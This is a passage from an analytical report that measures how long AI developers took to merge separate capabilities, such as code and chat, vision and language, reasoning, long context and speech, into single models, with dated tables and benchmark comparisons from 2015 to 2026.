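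The two intervals of 23 months measure how long DeepMind took to make a method more general. No merger took place by the strict definition, so the intervals are weak evidence about how quickly abilities come together in one model. DeepMind also had little reason to attempt a merger. AlphaZero overtook Elmo after less than two hours of training, although with 5,000 processors generating practice games, and nobody needed a single program that could play both shogi and Go.

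### Many tasks in one network

Other researchers did share weights between tasks. *Multi-task Sequence to Sequence Learning* (November 2015) combined translation with either image captioning or parsing (working out a sentence's grammatical structure). German-to-English translation and captioning could share only the half of the network that produced the English text, because one task started from German text and the other from a picture.

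Google's MultiModel came 19 months later, in June 2017. *One Model To Learn Them All* (2017) describes how Google trained this single network on eight tasks at once, including image classification, captioning, speech recognition, parsing and several translation tasks. Separate input components converted text, images, sound and categories into a common form, and all the tasks shared the rest of the network.

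MultiModel performed worse than the best specialised systems of its day. A fairer test of sharing is to compare MultiModel with the same network trained on one task at a time. In that comparison, tasks with little data did better when trained alongside others, and parsing improved even when the added task was labelling photographs, which involves no grammar. In its announcement of MultiModel, Google Research predicted that such models would be "the next step in deep learning" and would eventually solve problems out of reach of narrow networks. The field did move in that direction, but MultiModel's design was not widely adopted.

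In May 2020, 35 months after MultiModel, OpenAI took a simpler approach with GPT-3, training a much larger network to predict the next token of web pages, books and other text. A user could describe a task in the prompt, perhaps with a few examples, and the model would continue the text. Translation, summarising and answering questions all took this form, so OpenAI did not need a separate component for each. GPT-3 often performed worse than systems trained for a single task. Its many language skills arrived together, so their merge interval in this model is zero.

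Gato, which DeepMind published in May 2022, applied the same idea to games and robots. It had 1.2 billion weights, and DeepMind trained it on 604 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, a real robot arm that stacked blocks, image captioning and chat. Reed and colleagues turned all of this into one kind of sequence:

- Text became pieces of words, numbered from 0 to 31,999.
- Button presses became whole numbers from 0 to 1,023.
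- Continuous quantities, such as the force at a robot's joint, became one of 1,024 levels, numbered from 32,000 upwards.
- Images became squares of 16 by 16 pixels, in reading order.

Training then consisted of predicting the next token, as in a language model. For a sequence $s_1, s_2, \dots$ the quantity to make small was

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{l} m_l \,\log p_\theta\!\left(s_l \mid s_1, \dots, s_{l-1}\right)$$

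where $m_l$ is 1 for text and actions, and 0 for images and other observations, which Gato had to read but not predict.

Gato learned these games and the other simulated tasks by imitating recordings of specialist agents, which had themselves learned by reinforcement learning. Developers now do something similar when they train a student model on its teachers' answers. On more than 450 of the 604 tasks, Gato scored at least half as well as the specialist, counting random play as zero. On the robot arm, it did about as well as a model trained only for that job. Reed and colleagues describe its conversational replies as often superficial or factually wrong.

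The clearest comparison between Gato and a specialist model is on Atari games. Gato reached the average human score in 23 games. When DeepMind trained a model of the same architecture and size on Atari alone, it reached that score in 44 of 51 games, and in the other seven, the players whose recorded games it learned from were themselves below human level. Training on many kinds of tasks seems to have nearly halved the number of games Gato could play at human level. Part of that drop may reflect less practice on Atari rather than interference from other tasks, since only about a fifth of Gato's training sequences came from Atari. Reed and colleagues expected a bigger model to do better, but they had kept Gato small so that it could control a robot in real time.

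They also tested whether learning one task helped with another. They held four tasks out of pretraining, pretrained a smaller version of the model (364 million weights) on different mixtures of data, and then fine-tuned it on a limited number of demonstrations of each task. Pretraining on everything worked best for swinging up a pole and for a simulated assembly job. Pretraining on only text and images didn't help with the pole and made performance on the assembly job worse. Text and images helped in a foraging task set in a three-dimensional world, possibly because the scenes looked natural enough for the model to use what it had learned from photographs. In Atari boxing, a network with no pretraining seemed to learn better than the pretrained ones.

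The results suggest that one task helps another when their inputs look alike. Overlapping inputs also cause the errors in weight merging, so similar tasks may benefit most from joint training but also have the largest errors when separately trained models are merged.

### Code and conversation

Coding and conversation are the first pair of abilities in this history to resemble a present-day merger, because OpenAI offered them in separate products before offering both in one.

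In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) made Codex, the coding specialist, by further training GPT models with up to 12 billion weights on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub. They tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems in which the model writes a function from a short description and automatic tests check whether the code works. With one attempt per problem, Codex solved 28.8 percent. GPT-3 solved none, although OpenAI had earlier found that it could write simple programs without being explicitly trained to.

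GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, already had some ability with both general text and code. Its training data was 8 percent code, and it solved 11.4 percent of the HumanEval programming problems. If that counts as being able to program, the first-anywhere interval for general text and code is zero. But Chen and colleagues found that a Codex model with a twentieth of the weights did about as well, so a developer who cared only about code had good reason to build a specialized model.

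Following instructions was also a separate ability at first. OpenAI's model card for InstructGPT, dated January 2022 and reproduced in IC3 DevOps' *InstructGPT Model Card*, describes the model as GPT-3 fine-tuned with human feedback. So by early 2022 OpenAI had two specialized models from the same family, one for code and one for following instructions.

OpenAI's account of what came next contains no step that joins the weights of those two specialists. It describes a new series, GPT-3.5, trained on a blend of text and code from before the last quarter of 2021:

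1. The base model, code-davinci-002, continued text and code, and OpenAI recommended it for pure code completion.
2. OpenAI built text-davinci-002, which followed instructions, on top of that base. An improved version, text-davinci-003, came later.
3. ChatGPT was another fine-tuned member of the series. According to OpenAI, the GPT-3.5 model behind it finished training in early 2022.

For ChatGPT, OpenAI reused the InstructGPT method with new data. Its trainers wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT examples, which it had converted into dialogue. Trainers also ranked replies, and reinforcement learning then made highly ranked replies more likely. The base model could already program, and fine-tuning added the conversational manner, so OpenAI did not have to divide one training run between the two.

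ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, according to LIMSWiki, ten months after InstructGPT's model card in January 2022. The start date is debatable because OpenAI had offered an earlier instruction-following model as a beta. If previews count and customers could use that beta before Codex, the interval starts with the Codex paper in July 2021 and is 16 months.

The end date is also uncertain. Customers could use both abilities in one set of weights, text-davinci-002, before ChatGPT existed, and the underlying training was over by early 2022. The purely technical delay may have been only weeks. Outsiders could hardly have known this, because OpenAI had not announced GPT-3.5 before it released ChatGPT (AIwire, 2022), so anyone who dated the merger from news coverage would have placed it months too late.

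### Images and language

OpenAI's CLIP, from March 2021, was mainly an image model with limited language ability, and it could not write sentences. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes how OpenAI trained it on 400 million images paired with text to recognise which text belonged with which image. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with candidate descriptions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the best match. It could compete with systems trained for one set of categories.

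OpenAI had also tried the more general approach. The same paper reports an experiment with a model that learned to write captions, but CLIP was much more efficient at recognising categories without task-specific training. So this separation was partly a choice. OpenAI could train a model to produce language about images, but that model needed more computing to do as well on the task OpenAI was measuring.

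GPT-3 already existed, so the clock for combining image recognition with fluent language starts with CLIP. It can stop in several places.

| What stops the clock | Date | Months since CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind publishes Flamingo | April 2022 | 13 |
| OpenAI announces GPT-4 | March 2023 | 24 |
| Users get image input in GPT-4 | About September 2023 | 30 |

*Flamingo* (2022) describes a model that could take images as input and answer in text. DeepMind connected an existing vision model to an existing language model and trained only the new layers between them, leaving the weights of both models unchanged. This was a quick way to combine both abilities in one network, but this report does not count it as a merger because DeepMind did not offer Flamingo to the public.

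*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey, describes how OpenAI announced GPT-4 as a model that takes text and images and produces text. Speech and image output came later, with GPT-4o. Examples in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) already show GPT-4 using vision and language together. In one, it explains what is odd about a picture of a man ironing clothes on the roof of a moving taxi. In another, it reads pages of the InstructGPT paper as images, summarises them and explains a diagram.

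Customers had to wait for image input after OpenAI announced it in March 2023, although the company evidently had a working model by then. *The Dawn of LMMs* (September 2023) tests the version with image input under the name GPT-4V and distinguishes it from "GPT-4 (no vision)", the version people had been using until then. Taking the study's month as an approximate release date gives a same-developer interval of about 30 months, compared with 24 months to the announcement.

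The first-anywhere interval is probably shorter than thirty months. *The Dawn of LMMs* cites many earlier models that took both images and text, and the interval would end sooner if any of them was available to the public.

### What carries over to current models

Two changes removed much of the engineering that had kept tasks separate, and current models use both. The first is a shared token format. MuZero's designers had to encode a chess move, a Go move and an Atari button press in different ways, and MultiModel needed a separate input component for each kind of data. Adding a task to Gato mostly meant writing it as a sequence and collecting examples, although images still went through a small component of their own. Coding, reasoning and conversation are even easier to add because all three are already text.

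The second change is large-scale pretraining, which gives every later specialist the same starting point. Its main benefit may be faster training. Chen and colleagues were surprised to find that starting Codex from GPT-3 rather than random weights sped up training but did not improve the final result. They suspected that their code dataset was so large that the starting point no longer mattered. Meta's researchers found a clearer advantage with Code Llama, a coding model based on the general model Llama 2. *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, for a given budget, fine-tuning the general model beat training the same architecture on code alone. The two findings are compatible if pretraining reduces the later training needed without improving the best achievable result, and less training shortens a merge interval.

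Gato's performance losses on Atari are harder to generalize from, because its 1.2 billion weights had to cover hundreds of tasks, many with little in common. Joint training reduced performance far less in Xie and colleagues' small language models, but those combined only three specialities.

Several of these cases are too unlike current models to count in a base rate. AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero do not belong in it because their abilities never shared weights. MultiModel was a research prototype with purpose-built parts, and it combined laboratory tasks rather than abilities that customers could already get in separate general-purpose products. Gato used one set of weights for everything, but it mostly imitated game-playing and robot-control agents, and DeepMind published it as research rather than as a product. Flamingo does not count because DeepMind did not release it to the public.

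That leaves combining code with conversation, which took 10 to 16 months, and combining images with language, which took about 30. Both involved pretrained models from one developer and ended in a public release, so they are reasonable comparisons, depending on the reference class. Neither interval cleanly measures technical difficulty, because OpenAI had each combined model for months before most people could use it.

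## How long have reasoning, coding and long context taken to merge since 2024?

Reasoning, coding and long context all work on text and usually share a base model, so merging them should be easier than most earlier mergers. Reasoning is a good place to start because it reached customers as a separate product on a known date, and other companies soon began combining it with what they already had.

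Exact dates below come mostly from developers' announcements and release notes. Dates given only as a month come from the general release history, with no dated announcement to confirm them, so intervals calculated from them could be wrong by several weeks.

### What o1-preview could not do

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's reasoning model scored 83 percent on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, against 13 percent for GPT-4o. But o1-preview could not browse the web or accept files and images, so customers had to choose between its stronger reasoning and GPT-4o's ability to read images. OpenAI (2024) acknowledged that GPT-4o would be more capable in many common cases for the time being.

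Image input came first, on 5 December 2024, when OpenAI took o1 out of preview in ChatGPT and announced that it could reason about uploaded pictures, in a post quoted in TechRadar's *ChatGPT o1 goes live*. This was 84 days after the release of o1-preview. Developers waited until 17 December, or 96 days, for a version that had been trained further since the ChatGPT release (OpenAI, *o1 and new tools for developers*, 2024). OpenAI had already listed image uploads as a planned feature when it launched o1-preview, so the 84 days measure how long the company took to carry out a plan. Neither announcement compares o1 with GPT-4o on images, so it is unclear whether o1 matched it.

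Long context took longer to merge. Google began offering Gemini 1.5 Pro, with its million-token window, in preview on 9 April 2024, and opened a 2-million-token window to everyone on 27 June. According to Google's release notes, the company's first reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, followed on 19 December. It could take in only 32,000 tokens. An update on 21 January 2025 raised the limit to 1 million, according to 9to5Google's *Updated Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental model now available* (2025).

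The first-anywhere interval for reasoning and a million-token context is therefore 131 days, from o1-preview to the January update. It splits into two very different waits:

$$131 = 98 + 33$$

Google released its own reasoning model 98 days after OpenAI did, and gave that model a long context window 33 days later. No company had both capabilities until Google released its reasoning model, so three quarters of the 131 days was spent on Google catching up with OpenAI rather than on merging the capabilities.

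The evidence on parity is thin. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability score, and its *Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Jan 2025)* gives the updated model 134 points. Google's general model of September 2024 scores 130, OpenAI's o1 of 17 December scores 141, and DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released the day before Google's update, scores 139. Google's merged model thus scored higher than the company's earlier general model but lower than the best reasoning models from other companies. A proper parity test would compare it with the December version, which had a short context window.

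### Quick answers and reasoning in one model

Two much smaller hybrid models came out before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2025 and which is usually credited as the first hybrid. Counting to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release would make the first-anywhere interval 165 days, but the earlier models make it shorter.

PromptLayer's *granite-3.2-8b-instruct-preview*, a third-party listing, dates IBM's Granite 3.2 preview, which has 8 billion weights, to 7 February. Nous Research dates its DeepHermes 3, also with 8 billion weights, to 14 February and describes it as having "deep reasoning and chat modes". Users switch between the modes by changing the system prompt, the instructions a model reads before a conversation. OpenRouter's *Nous* calls DeepHermes 3 one of the first models to unify the two modes, though it gives the date as 28 February, two weeks later than Nous Research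 does.

The interval from o1-preview is 148 days to Granite, 155 to DeepHermes and 165 to Claude. I use 148 days because the definition of a merger doesn't require a frontier model. If the third-party date for Granite is wrong, using DeepHermes instead would lengthen the interval by only a week.

IBM explained the switch in *Bringing reasoning to Granite*, arguing that long reasoning uses more computing than many requests justify. The company also reported that its preview kept its resistance to harmful prompts on the AttaQ test, and said that training techniques such as those behind R1 can make a model less safe. When the full release followed, Plowden (2025), in *IBM Granite 3.2*, claimed better performance on complex instructions "with no sacrifice to general performance". This is the seller's own claim, about a feature IBM still called experimental.

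IBM, Nous Research and Anthropic had not previously sold a separate reasoning model, so all three have a same-developer interval of zero. The 148 days measure how long reasoning took to spread beyond OpenAI to a company that preferred to build it into a general model. They include no time that a company spent joining two finished models of its own.

### OpenAI's slower mergers

OpenAI had reasoning before anyone else but took much longer than Google to combine reasoning with a million-token context. In April 2025 it released its first model with a context window that long, GPT-4.1, a general model without long reasoning. GPT-5.4 combined the two about 11 months later, on 5 March 2026.

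Even then, OpenAI left ChatGPT's context window unchanged from the previous model. In Codex, the million-token window was experimental, and requests longer than 272,000 tokens counted double against a customer's usage limit. heise online's *GPT-5.4* adds that Codex did not switch the long window on by default, and that API customers paid more for an entire session once a prompt passed 272,000 tokens. OpenAI didn't explain the delay, but these terms suggest that the cost of serving long inputs was at least part of the reason.

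OpenAI's specialist coding models, the Codex line, took about six months to merge back into its general models, from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.4. This merger is harder to interpret because the general models could already write code, so the main question is how much better the specialist models were.

On SWE-Bench Pro, the gap was small: 55.6 percent for GPT-5.2, the previous general model, and 56.8 for the specialist GPT-5.3-Codex. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.2 scored 62.2 and the specialist 77.3. GPT-5.4 scored 75.1, so the new general model closed most of the gap:

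$$\frac{75.1 - 62.2}{77.3 - 62.2} = \frac{12.9}{15.1} \approx 85\%$$

This only loosely resembles Xie and colleagues' recovery measure, because OpenAI has not disclosed whether GPT-5.4 and the specialist both descend from GPT-5.2.

GPT-5.3-Codex, the coding specialist, had also kept its general abilities. On GDPval, a test of office work in 44 occupations, it and GPT-5.2 both scored 70.9 percent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it scored 92.6 percent and GPT-5.2 scored 92.4. Judging by these tests, a customer could have treated GPT-5.3-Codex as the merged model a month before OpenAI offered one. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro* notes that OpenAI had released no GPT-5.3 Thinking model, only the Codex variant, so for that month the coding specialist was the newest reasoning model OpenAI sold. The six months seem to reflect how OpenAI organised its releases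 at least as much as any difficulty in combining coding with general reasoning.

The longest interval in the record is for merging quick answers with reasoning. The GPT-5 launch in August 2025 only put a router in front of separate models. By the time of GPT-5.4, API customers could set one model's reasoning effort anywhere from none to very high, and OpenAI also tested GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off. OpenAI was therefore selling a hybrid model by 11 December 2025, when it released GPT-5.2, so the merger took at most 455 days from the release of o1-preview.

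OpenAI continued to offer separate models in ChatGPT, while another group of customers got the same two capabilities in one model. It released GPT-5.3 Instant two days before GPT-5.4 and wrote that it expected its Instant and Thinking models "to evolve at different speeds".

### DeepSeek, Mistral and MiniMax

DeepSeek has merged separate model lines twice. In September 2024, DeepSeek-V2.5 replaced a chat model from May and a coding model from June, an interval of about three months. The interval is about ten months if counted from the company's first chat and coding models, from November 2023. The three-month figure is based on models of the same generation and is more useful for forecasting the merging step, but the ten-month figure follows the formal definition.

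The second merger combined V3, a general model from December 2024, with R1, the reasoning model from 20 January 2025. V3.1 offered both modes in August 2025, about seven months after R1. Nine months is also defensible, since previews count here and DeepSeek let the public try an early version of R1 in November 2024. DeepSeek claimed that V3.1 in thinking mode gave answers comparable to those of the latest R1 in less time, which would mean it matched R1 on reasoning.

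*DeepSeek-V4*, released on 24 April 2026, combines a million-token context window and three levels of reasoning in the same weights. DeepSeek had not sold a million-token model before, so its interval for merging long context with reasoning is zero.

Mistral, a French developer, released separate models for coding and reasoning in 2025, Devstral in May and Magistral in June. It merged the two lines in 2026, more than six months later, first in Mistral Small 4 and then in the larger Medium 3.5. The Decoder's *Mistral's new flagship Medium 3.5* reports that Medium 3.5 replaced Magistral and the general-purpose Medium 3.1 in Mistral's chat app, and Devstral 2 in its coding tool. Reasoning became a setting that can be changed for each request.

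Mistral replaced three models with Medium 3.5, which suggests that it considered the merged model good enough for all their users. That doesn't establish that Medium 3.5 performs as well as the models it replaced. Mistral published a score of 77.6 percent for it on SWE-Bench Verified, another test of software repairs, but this shows parity with Devstral 2 only if Devstral 2 took the same test under the same conditions and scored about the same. A merged model can also need a lot of computation. Medium 3.5 uses all of its 128 billion weights for every token, whereas Mistral Small 4 uses only 6 billion of its 119 billion. The Decoder calls Medium 3.5's design expensive to run but easier to ship as a single model for chat, reasoning, code and agents.

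The Chinese developer MiniMax released models with long context and image input in January 2025, and M2, a model aimed at coding and agentic work, in October 2025. About seven months later, on 1 June 2026, it released M3, which had coding, image and video input, and a million-token context window. MiniMax described M3 as the only model with public weights to combine all three.

M3 also helps explain why long context can hold up a merger. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to compare each token with the tokens before it. With full attention, an input eight times as long needs roughly 64 times as many comparisons. MiniMax replaced this with sparse attention, which works roughly as follows:

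1. Divide the earlier text into blocks.
2. Make a quick estimate of which blocks matter for the current token.
3. Carry out the detailed comparison only with those blocks.

At a context length of 1 million tokens, M3 needs one twentieth of the computing per token that the previous generation needed. DeepSeek made a similar change, and at that length its larger V4 model uses 27 percent as much computing per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10 percent as much memory to store what it has already read.

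Changes like these alter the design of the network, so a developer cannot add them to an existing specialist by summing weight changes and probably has to pretrain a new base model first. A million-token window may therefore not be available until the next generation of models.

The newest releases are less useful for measuring intervals. Google made Gemini 4 Argon generally available on 13 October 2026 for complex coding, agentic, mathematical and scientific tasks, but these were not new combinations for a Gemini model. MiniMax's M4 has no printed release date, though its image files are dated 2 December 2026. MiniMax trained specialists in 28 domains and then merged them into M4. It never offered the specialists to customers as separate products, so there is no merge interval to measure. As more developers train specialists privately and combine them before release, public launch records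 will capture less of the merging.

### Olympiad mathematics

Another case comes from research at Google DeepMind, which in July 2024 tested two specialist systems on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems, a silver-medal score. In July 2025, a version of Gemini, Google's general model, achieved a gold-medal score by solving five of that year's six problems, and it wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

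The two results came twelve months apart, but this was not a merger by the definition used here. The public could not use either specialist, and Google did not present the Gemini system as a combination of their weights. General reasoning had improved enough to do well at the competition without the specialists. Computers can no longer check the proofs line by line, as they can with Lean, because the Gemini system writes them in ordinary language.

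This case matters for forecasts because a general model can overtake specialists without absorbing them. Someone waiting for an announcement that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry had been joined would not have noticed when a general model overtook them.

### The record in one table

The table gives each interval under the definitions above. "One set" means the two capabilities share one set of weights. Day counts are the differences between the dates shown.

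| Pair and developer | First capability | Second capability | Merger | Interval | Sense reached and evidence on parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First anywhere** | | | | | |
| Image input, reasoning | GPT-4 with images, about Sep 2023 | o1-preview, 12 Sep 2024 | o1, 5 Dec 2024 | 84 days | One set; no parity test |
| Million-token context, reasoning | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 9 Apr 2024 | o1-preview, 12 Sep 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 21 Jan 2025 | 131 days | One set; behind o1 and R1 on Epoch AI's index |
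| Quick answers, reasoning | ChatGPT, 30 Nov 2022 | o1-preview, 12 Sep 2024 | Granite 3.2 preview, 7 Feb 2025 | 148 days (Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 165) | One set; IBM claims no general loss |
| **Same developer** | | | | | |
| Google: long context, reasoning | 9 Apr 2024 | 19 Dec 2024 | 21 Jan 2025 | 33 days | One set; no test against the December version |
| OpenAI: image input, reasoning | About Sep 2023 | 12 Sep 2024 | 5 Dec 2024 | 84 days | One set; no parity test |
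| OpenAI: quick answers, reasoning | 30 Nov 2022 | 12 Sep 2024 | GPT-5.2, 11 Dec 2025, or earlier | At most 455 days | One set in the API; separate models in ChatGPT |
| OpenAI: reasoning, long context | 12 Sep 2024 | GPT-4.1, Apr 2025 | GPT-5.4, 5 Mar 2026 | About 11 months | One set; weak results on very long inputs |
| OpenAI: main line, Codex line | GPT-5, Aug 2025 | GPT-5-Codex, Sep 2025 | GPT-5.4, 5 Mar 2026 | About 6 months | About level: ahead on one coding test, behind on another |
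| DeepSeek: chat, coding | V2, May 2024 | Coder-V2, Jun 2024 | V2.5, Sep 2024 | About 3 months (10 from the first models) | One set; parity not established |
| DeepSeek: quick answers, reasoning | V3, Dec 2024 | R1, 20 Jan 2025 | V3.1, Aug 2025 | About 7 months (9 from the preview) | One set; DeepSeek claims parity |
| Mistral: coding, reasoning | Devstral, May 2025 | Magistral, Jun 2025 | Small 4, 2026 | More than 6 months | One set; later replaced the specialists |
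| MiniMax: long context and images, coding | Jan 2025 | M2, Oct 2025 | M3, 1 Jun 2026 | About 7 months | One set; parity not established |
| Anthropic, IBM, Nous: quick answers, reasoning | – | – | Feb 2025 | 0 | Never sold separately |
| DeepSeek: reasoning, long context | – | – | V4, 24 Apr 2026 | 0 | Long context never sold separately |
| **Not counted** | | | | | |
| Google DeepMind: olympiad proofs, geometry | AlphaProof, Jul 2024 | AlphaGeometry 2, Jul 2024 | Gemini, Jul 2025 | About 12 months | Specialists never public; higher medal, different exam |

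The table leaves out Qwen3, whose developers merged quick answers and reasoning, then separated them again within about three months. It also includes only pairs that merged, so its intervals are shorter than they would be if it covered all pairs of capabilities.

### Are first-anywhere intervals shorter?

The first-anywhere intervals run from 84 to 148 days. Leaving out the zeros and the olympiad case, the nine same-developer intervals run from 33 days to about 15 months, with a median of a little over six months. At first sight, the industry as a whole merges capabilities faster than a single company does, which makes sense because a first-anywhere interval ends as soon as any company succeeds.

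The interval for the same pair of capabilities varies widely between companies. For reasoning and long context, the first-anywhere interval is 131 days, but Google's own was 33 days and OpenAI's was about 330. For quick answers and reasoning, the first-anywhere interval is 148 days, but it was zero at three companies and up to 455 days at OpenAI. A single company's interval can be shorter because the first-anywhere interval also includes the time a second company needs to learn what the first one knows.

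An estimate of when any model will combine a new capability with long context should therefore include the time rivals need to copy that capability. For a company that already has both, the estimate should leave that time out, though a forecast for OpenAI based on Google's 33 days would have been very optimistic.

All three first-anywhere intervals also start with the release of o1-preview, so they all reflect how the industry responded to one unusually important new capability that every large developer was trying to reproduce. A less valuable capability might spread and merge more slowly.

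### Do followers take longer?

The table below measures something else: how long after the first merger anywhere each company released its own model with the same pair.

| Pair | First merger | Later mergers |
|---|---|---|
| Quick answers, reasoning | IBM, 7 Feb 2025 | Nous Research, 7 days later; Anthropic, 17 days; DeepSeek, about 6 months; OpenAI, at most 307 days; Mistral, about 11 months or more |
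| Reasoning, million-token context | Google, 21 Jan 2025 | OpenAI, 408 days later; DeepSeek, 458 days |

Some followers were more than a year behind, though their technology was not always weaker. OpenAI invented the reasoning model but was among the last to combine reasoning with quick answers. The companies that combined them early had no separate reasoning line, while OpenAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which took longer, each had one that customers already used.

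A successful specialist model may remove the pressure to merge, because customers who need reasoning can already buy it and the company can wait for the next general model. Alternatively, companies may differ in strategy, and those that wanted a single model from the start neither built a specialist nor waited. Both explanations would produce the same table, and there are too few companies to tell them apart.

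DeepSeek's long-context case shows that a late arrival does not imply a slow merger. DeepSeek released a reasoning model with a million-token window 458 days after Google, but its same-developer interval was zero, because long context and reasoning came together in V4. It spent nearly all of the delay making long inputs efficient to process. MiniMax's M3 came only 88 days after OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which offered the same three capabilities.

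### Have the intervals become shorter?

The time a developer takes to merge two of its own capabilities into one model has not clearly shortened since 2024, and the shortest intervals are among the earliest. Listed by the date when both capabilities became available, the intervals that started in 2024 were about three months at DeepSeek, 84 days and up to 455 days at OpenAI, and 33 days at Google. Those that started in 2025 were about seven months at DeepSeek, 11 at OpenAI, more than six at Mistral, six at OpenAI again and seven at MiniMax.

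This is more surprising because the table is biased toward short intervals for recent pairs. A pair that became separately available in early 2026 can appear only if it merged within months, since slower pairs have not merged yet. Yet none of the intervals beginning in 2025 is shorter than about six months.

The mergers before 2024 give some evidence that the intervals have shortened over the longer term. Code and conversation took 10 to 16 months to merge at OpenAI, and images and language took about 30. Most of the newer intervals are much shorter. But this compares two older cases with nine newer ones involving different capabilities, and images were probably harder to combine with text than reasoning was with coding.

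More frequent model releases give a company more chances to merge capabilities, but they don't shorten the merge interval unless the company uses one of those chances. OpenAI released several models between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 without giving its reasoning models a million-token context.

### Advertised and usable context

The size of the context window is the easiest number to find in an announcement, but it is a poor measure of whether long context and reasoning work together. *Gemini Thinks Faster* made this point about the January 2025 update. It welcomed the combination, assuming the model could really use its million tokens, which a benchmark would have to show.

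Later models have been measured, and their scores fall steeply as inputs grow. GPT-5.4's drop on Graphwalks was on a version of the test in which the model must search outward through a network. In another version, the model only has to name the points that link directly to a given point. This task is simpler to describe, but the score still falls from 89.8 percent on inputs up to 128,000 tokens to 32.4 percent on inputs above 256,000.

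The evidence for the larger DeepSeek-V4 model comes from MRCR, a test in which the model must retrieve a particular one of eight similar items hidden in a long conversation. Accuracy stays above 0.82 up to 256,000 tokens and falls to 0.59 at 1 million. These figures don't show that DeepSeek handles long inputs better than OpenAI does, because finding an item is a different task from tracing connections across the whole text.

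If a forecaster counts a context length as usable only when a model scores at least 80 percent on such a test, DeepSeek-V4 combines reasoning with about 256,000 usable tokens, and GPT-5.4 combines it with about 128,000. By that standard, neither model had merged reasoning with a million-token context when it was released. The 80 percent threshold is arbitrary, but any demanding threshold would have a similar effect. The January 2025 date for Google would also not count until someone produced a comparable score for that model.

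User reports support this. Heise online summarises discussions in which several people found that Codex lost track of what it was doing when its context window was full. The article also notes that with a million tokens of input, the first token of the answer can take more than two minutes to appear. Epoch AI similarly reports that on Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business, models sometimes go off course and lose large sums well before their context windows are full.

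Reasoning also takes up space in the context window, so a model working through a very long document has to fit both the document and its reasoning into the window. DeepSeek recommends a window of at least 384,000 tokens for V4's maximum reasoning mode. In tasks with tools, V4 keeps its earlier reasoning from one user message to the next.

Screen-based work fills the space even faster. Epoch AI assumes 250 tokens for each screenshot and two screenshots a second:

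$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{250 \times 2} = 2{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 33 \text{ minutes}$$

At that rate, a million tokens hold about half an hour of computer use. Epoch AI also estimated that context windows had been growing about thirtyfold a year and that frontier models were getting much better at using them, so the shortfall may close. The advertised window, though, gives only the earliest possible date for a merger. Models become able to reason well across a million tokens later, and developers' launch announcements rarely show how much later.

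## Which capabilities have stayed in separate models, and why?

Text-based capabilities have often merged into a general model within a year. Among speech, image generation, video generation and robot control, some capabilities joined a general model but were missing from its successors, and others have never been part of a company's leading model. Leaving them out of the record would make mergers look faster and more certain than they are.

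As before, dates given only as a month are less certain than exact ones.

### What the leading models take in and produce

Developers have merged input types much further than output types. On 24 October 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the technical page for the company's leading model, listed text and images as inputs and text as the only output. It marked OpenAI's API services for live speech, transcription, image generation and video as "Not supported". Astra can call an image-generation tool, so a customer may still get a picture, but a separate model generates it.

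Google's models accept more kinds of input. Gemini 3 Pro, its main model at the start of 2026, accepts text, images, video, audio and PDF files but returns only text, according to Google's *Gemini models*. For the newer Gemini 4 Argon, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* advertise video understanding and very long outputs but don't mention picture or speech output. CometAPI (2026), which resells access to models, lists text and images for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, though a reseller's summary is weaker evidence than Anthropic's own specification would be.

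Inputs are probably easier to merge than outputs because the model can still predict text once an added component has turned, for example, a photograph into tokens. To produce a photograph or a voice, the model has to learn a different kind of output.

### Speech at OpenAI

OpenAI released Whisper, which turns speech into text, in September 2022. ChatGPT's first voice feature used three models in sequence. One transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and a third read it aloud. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) says that this sequence could lose information between models and that the replies were slow and stilted.

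In May 2024, about 20 months after Whisper, OpenAI announced GPT-4o, which handled speech and text in one model. It released the voice output to customers some months later.

Later general models did not produce speech. GPT-5, which succeeded GPT-4o in August 2025, produced only text. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, notes that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a model from the GPT-4o era until July 2026. In spring 2026, that model was about two years old, although people who typed could use a much newer one.

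OpenAI released GPT-Realtime-2 to developers on 7 May 2026, nine months after GPT-5. *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) describes it as the company's first voice model with "GPT‑5‑class reasoning". Developers can choose among five levels of reasoning effort. The model's context window is 128,000 tokens, up from 32,000 but still far below the million that GPT-5.4 already accepted. Counting from the release of o1-preview, OpenAI took at most 602 days to combine speech with long reasoning, longer than any completed interval for text capabilities since 2024.

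Two months later, OpenAI separated the two again in ChatGPT, saying it had "decoupled" conversation from deeper work. GPT-Live, launched on 8 July 2026, listens and speaks at the same time, and decides many times a second whether to talk, wait, interrupt or use a tool. When a question needs a web search or long reasoning, GPT-Live passes it to GPT-5.5 and keeps the conversation going until the answer comes back.

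GPT-Live merges listening and speaking more closely than the old chain did, but it leaves difficult reasoning to another model. OpenAI reports that GPT-Live-1 does substantially better than the previous voice mode on GPQA, a test of expert-level science. Because GPT-5.5 was working in the background, the result is only weak evidence of how well the voice model reasons by itself.

### Images and video

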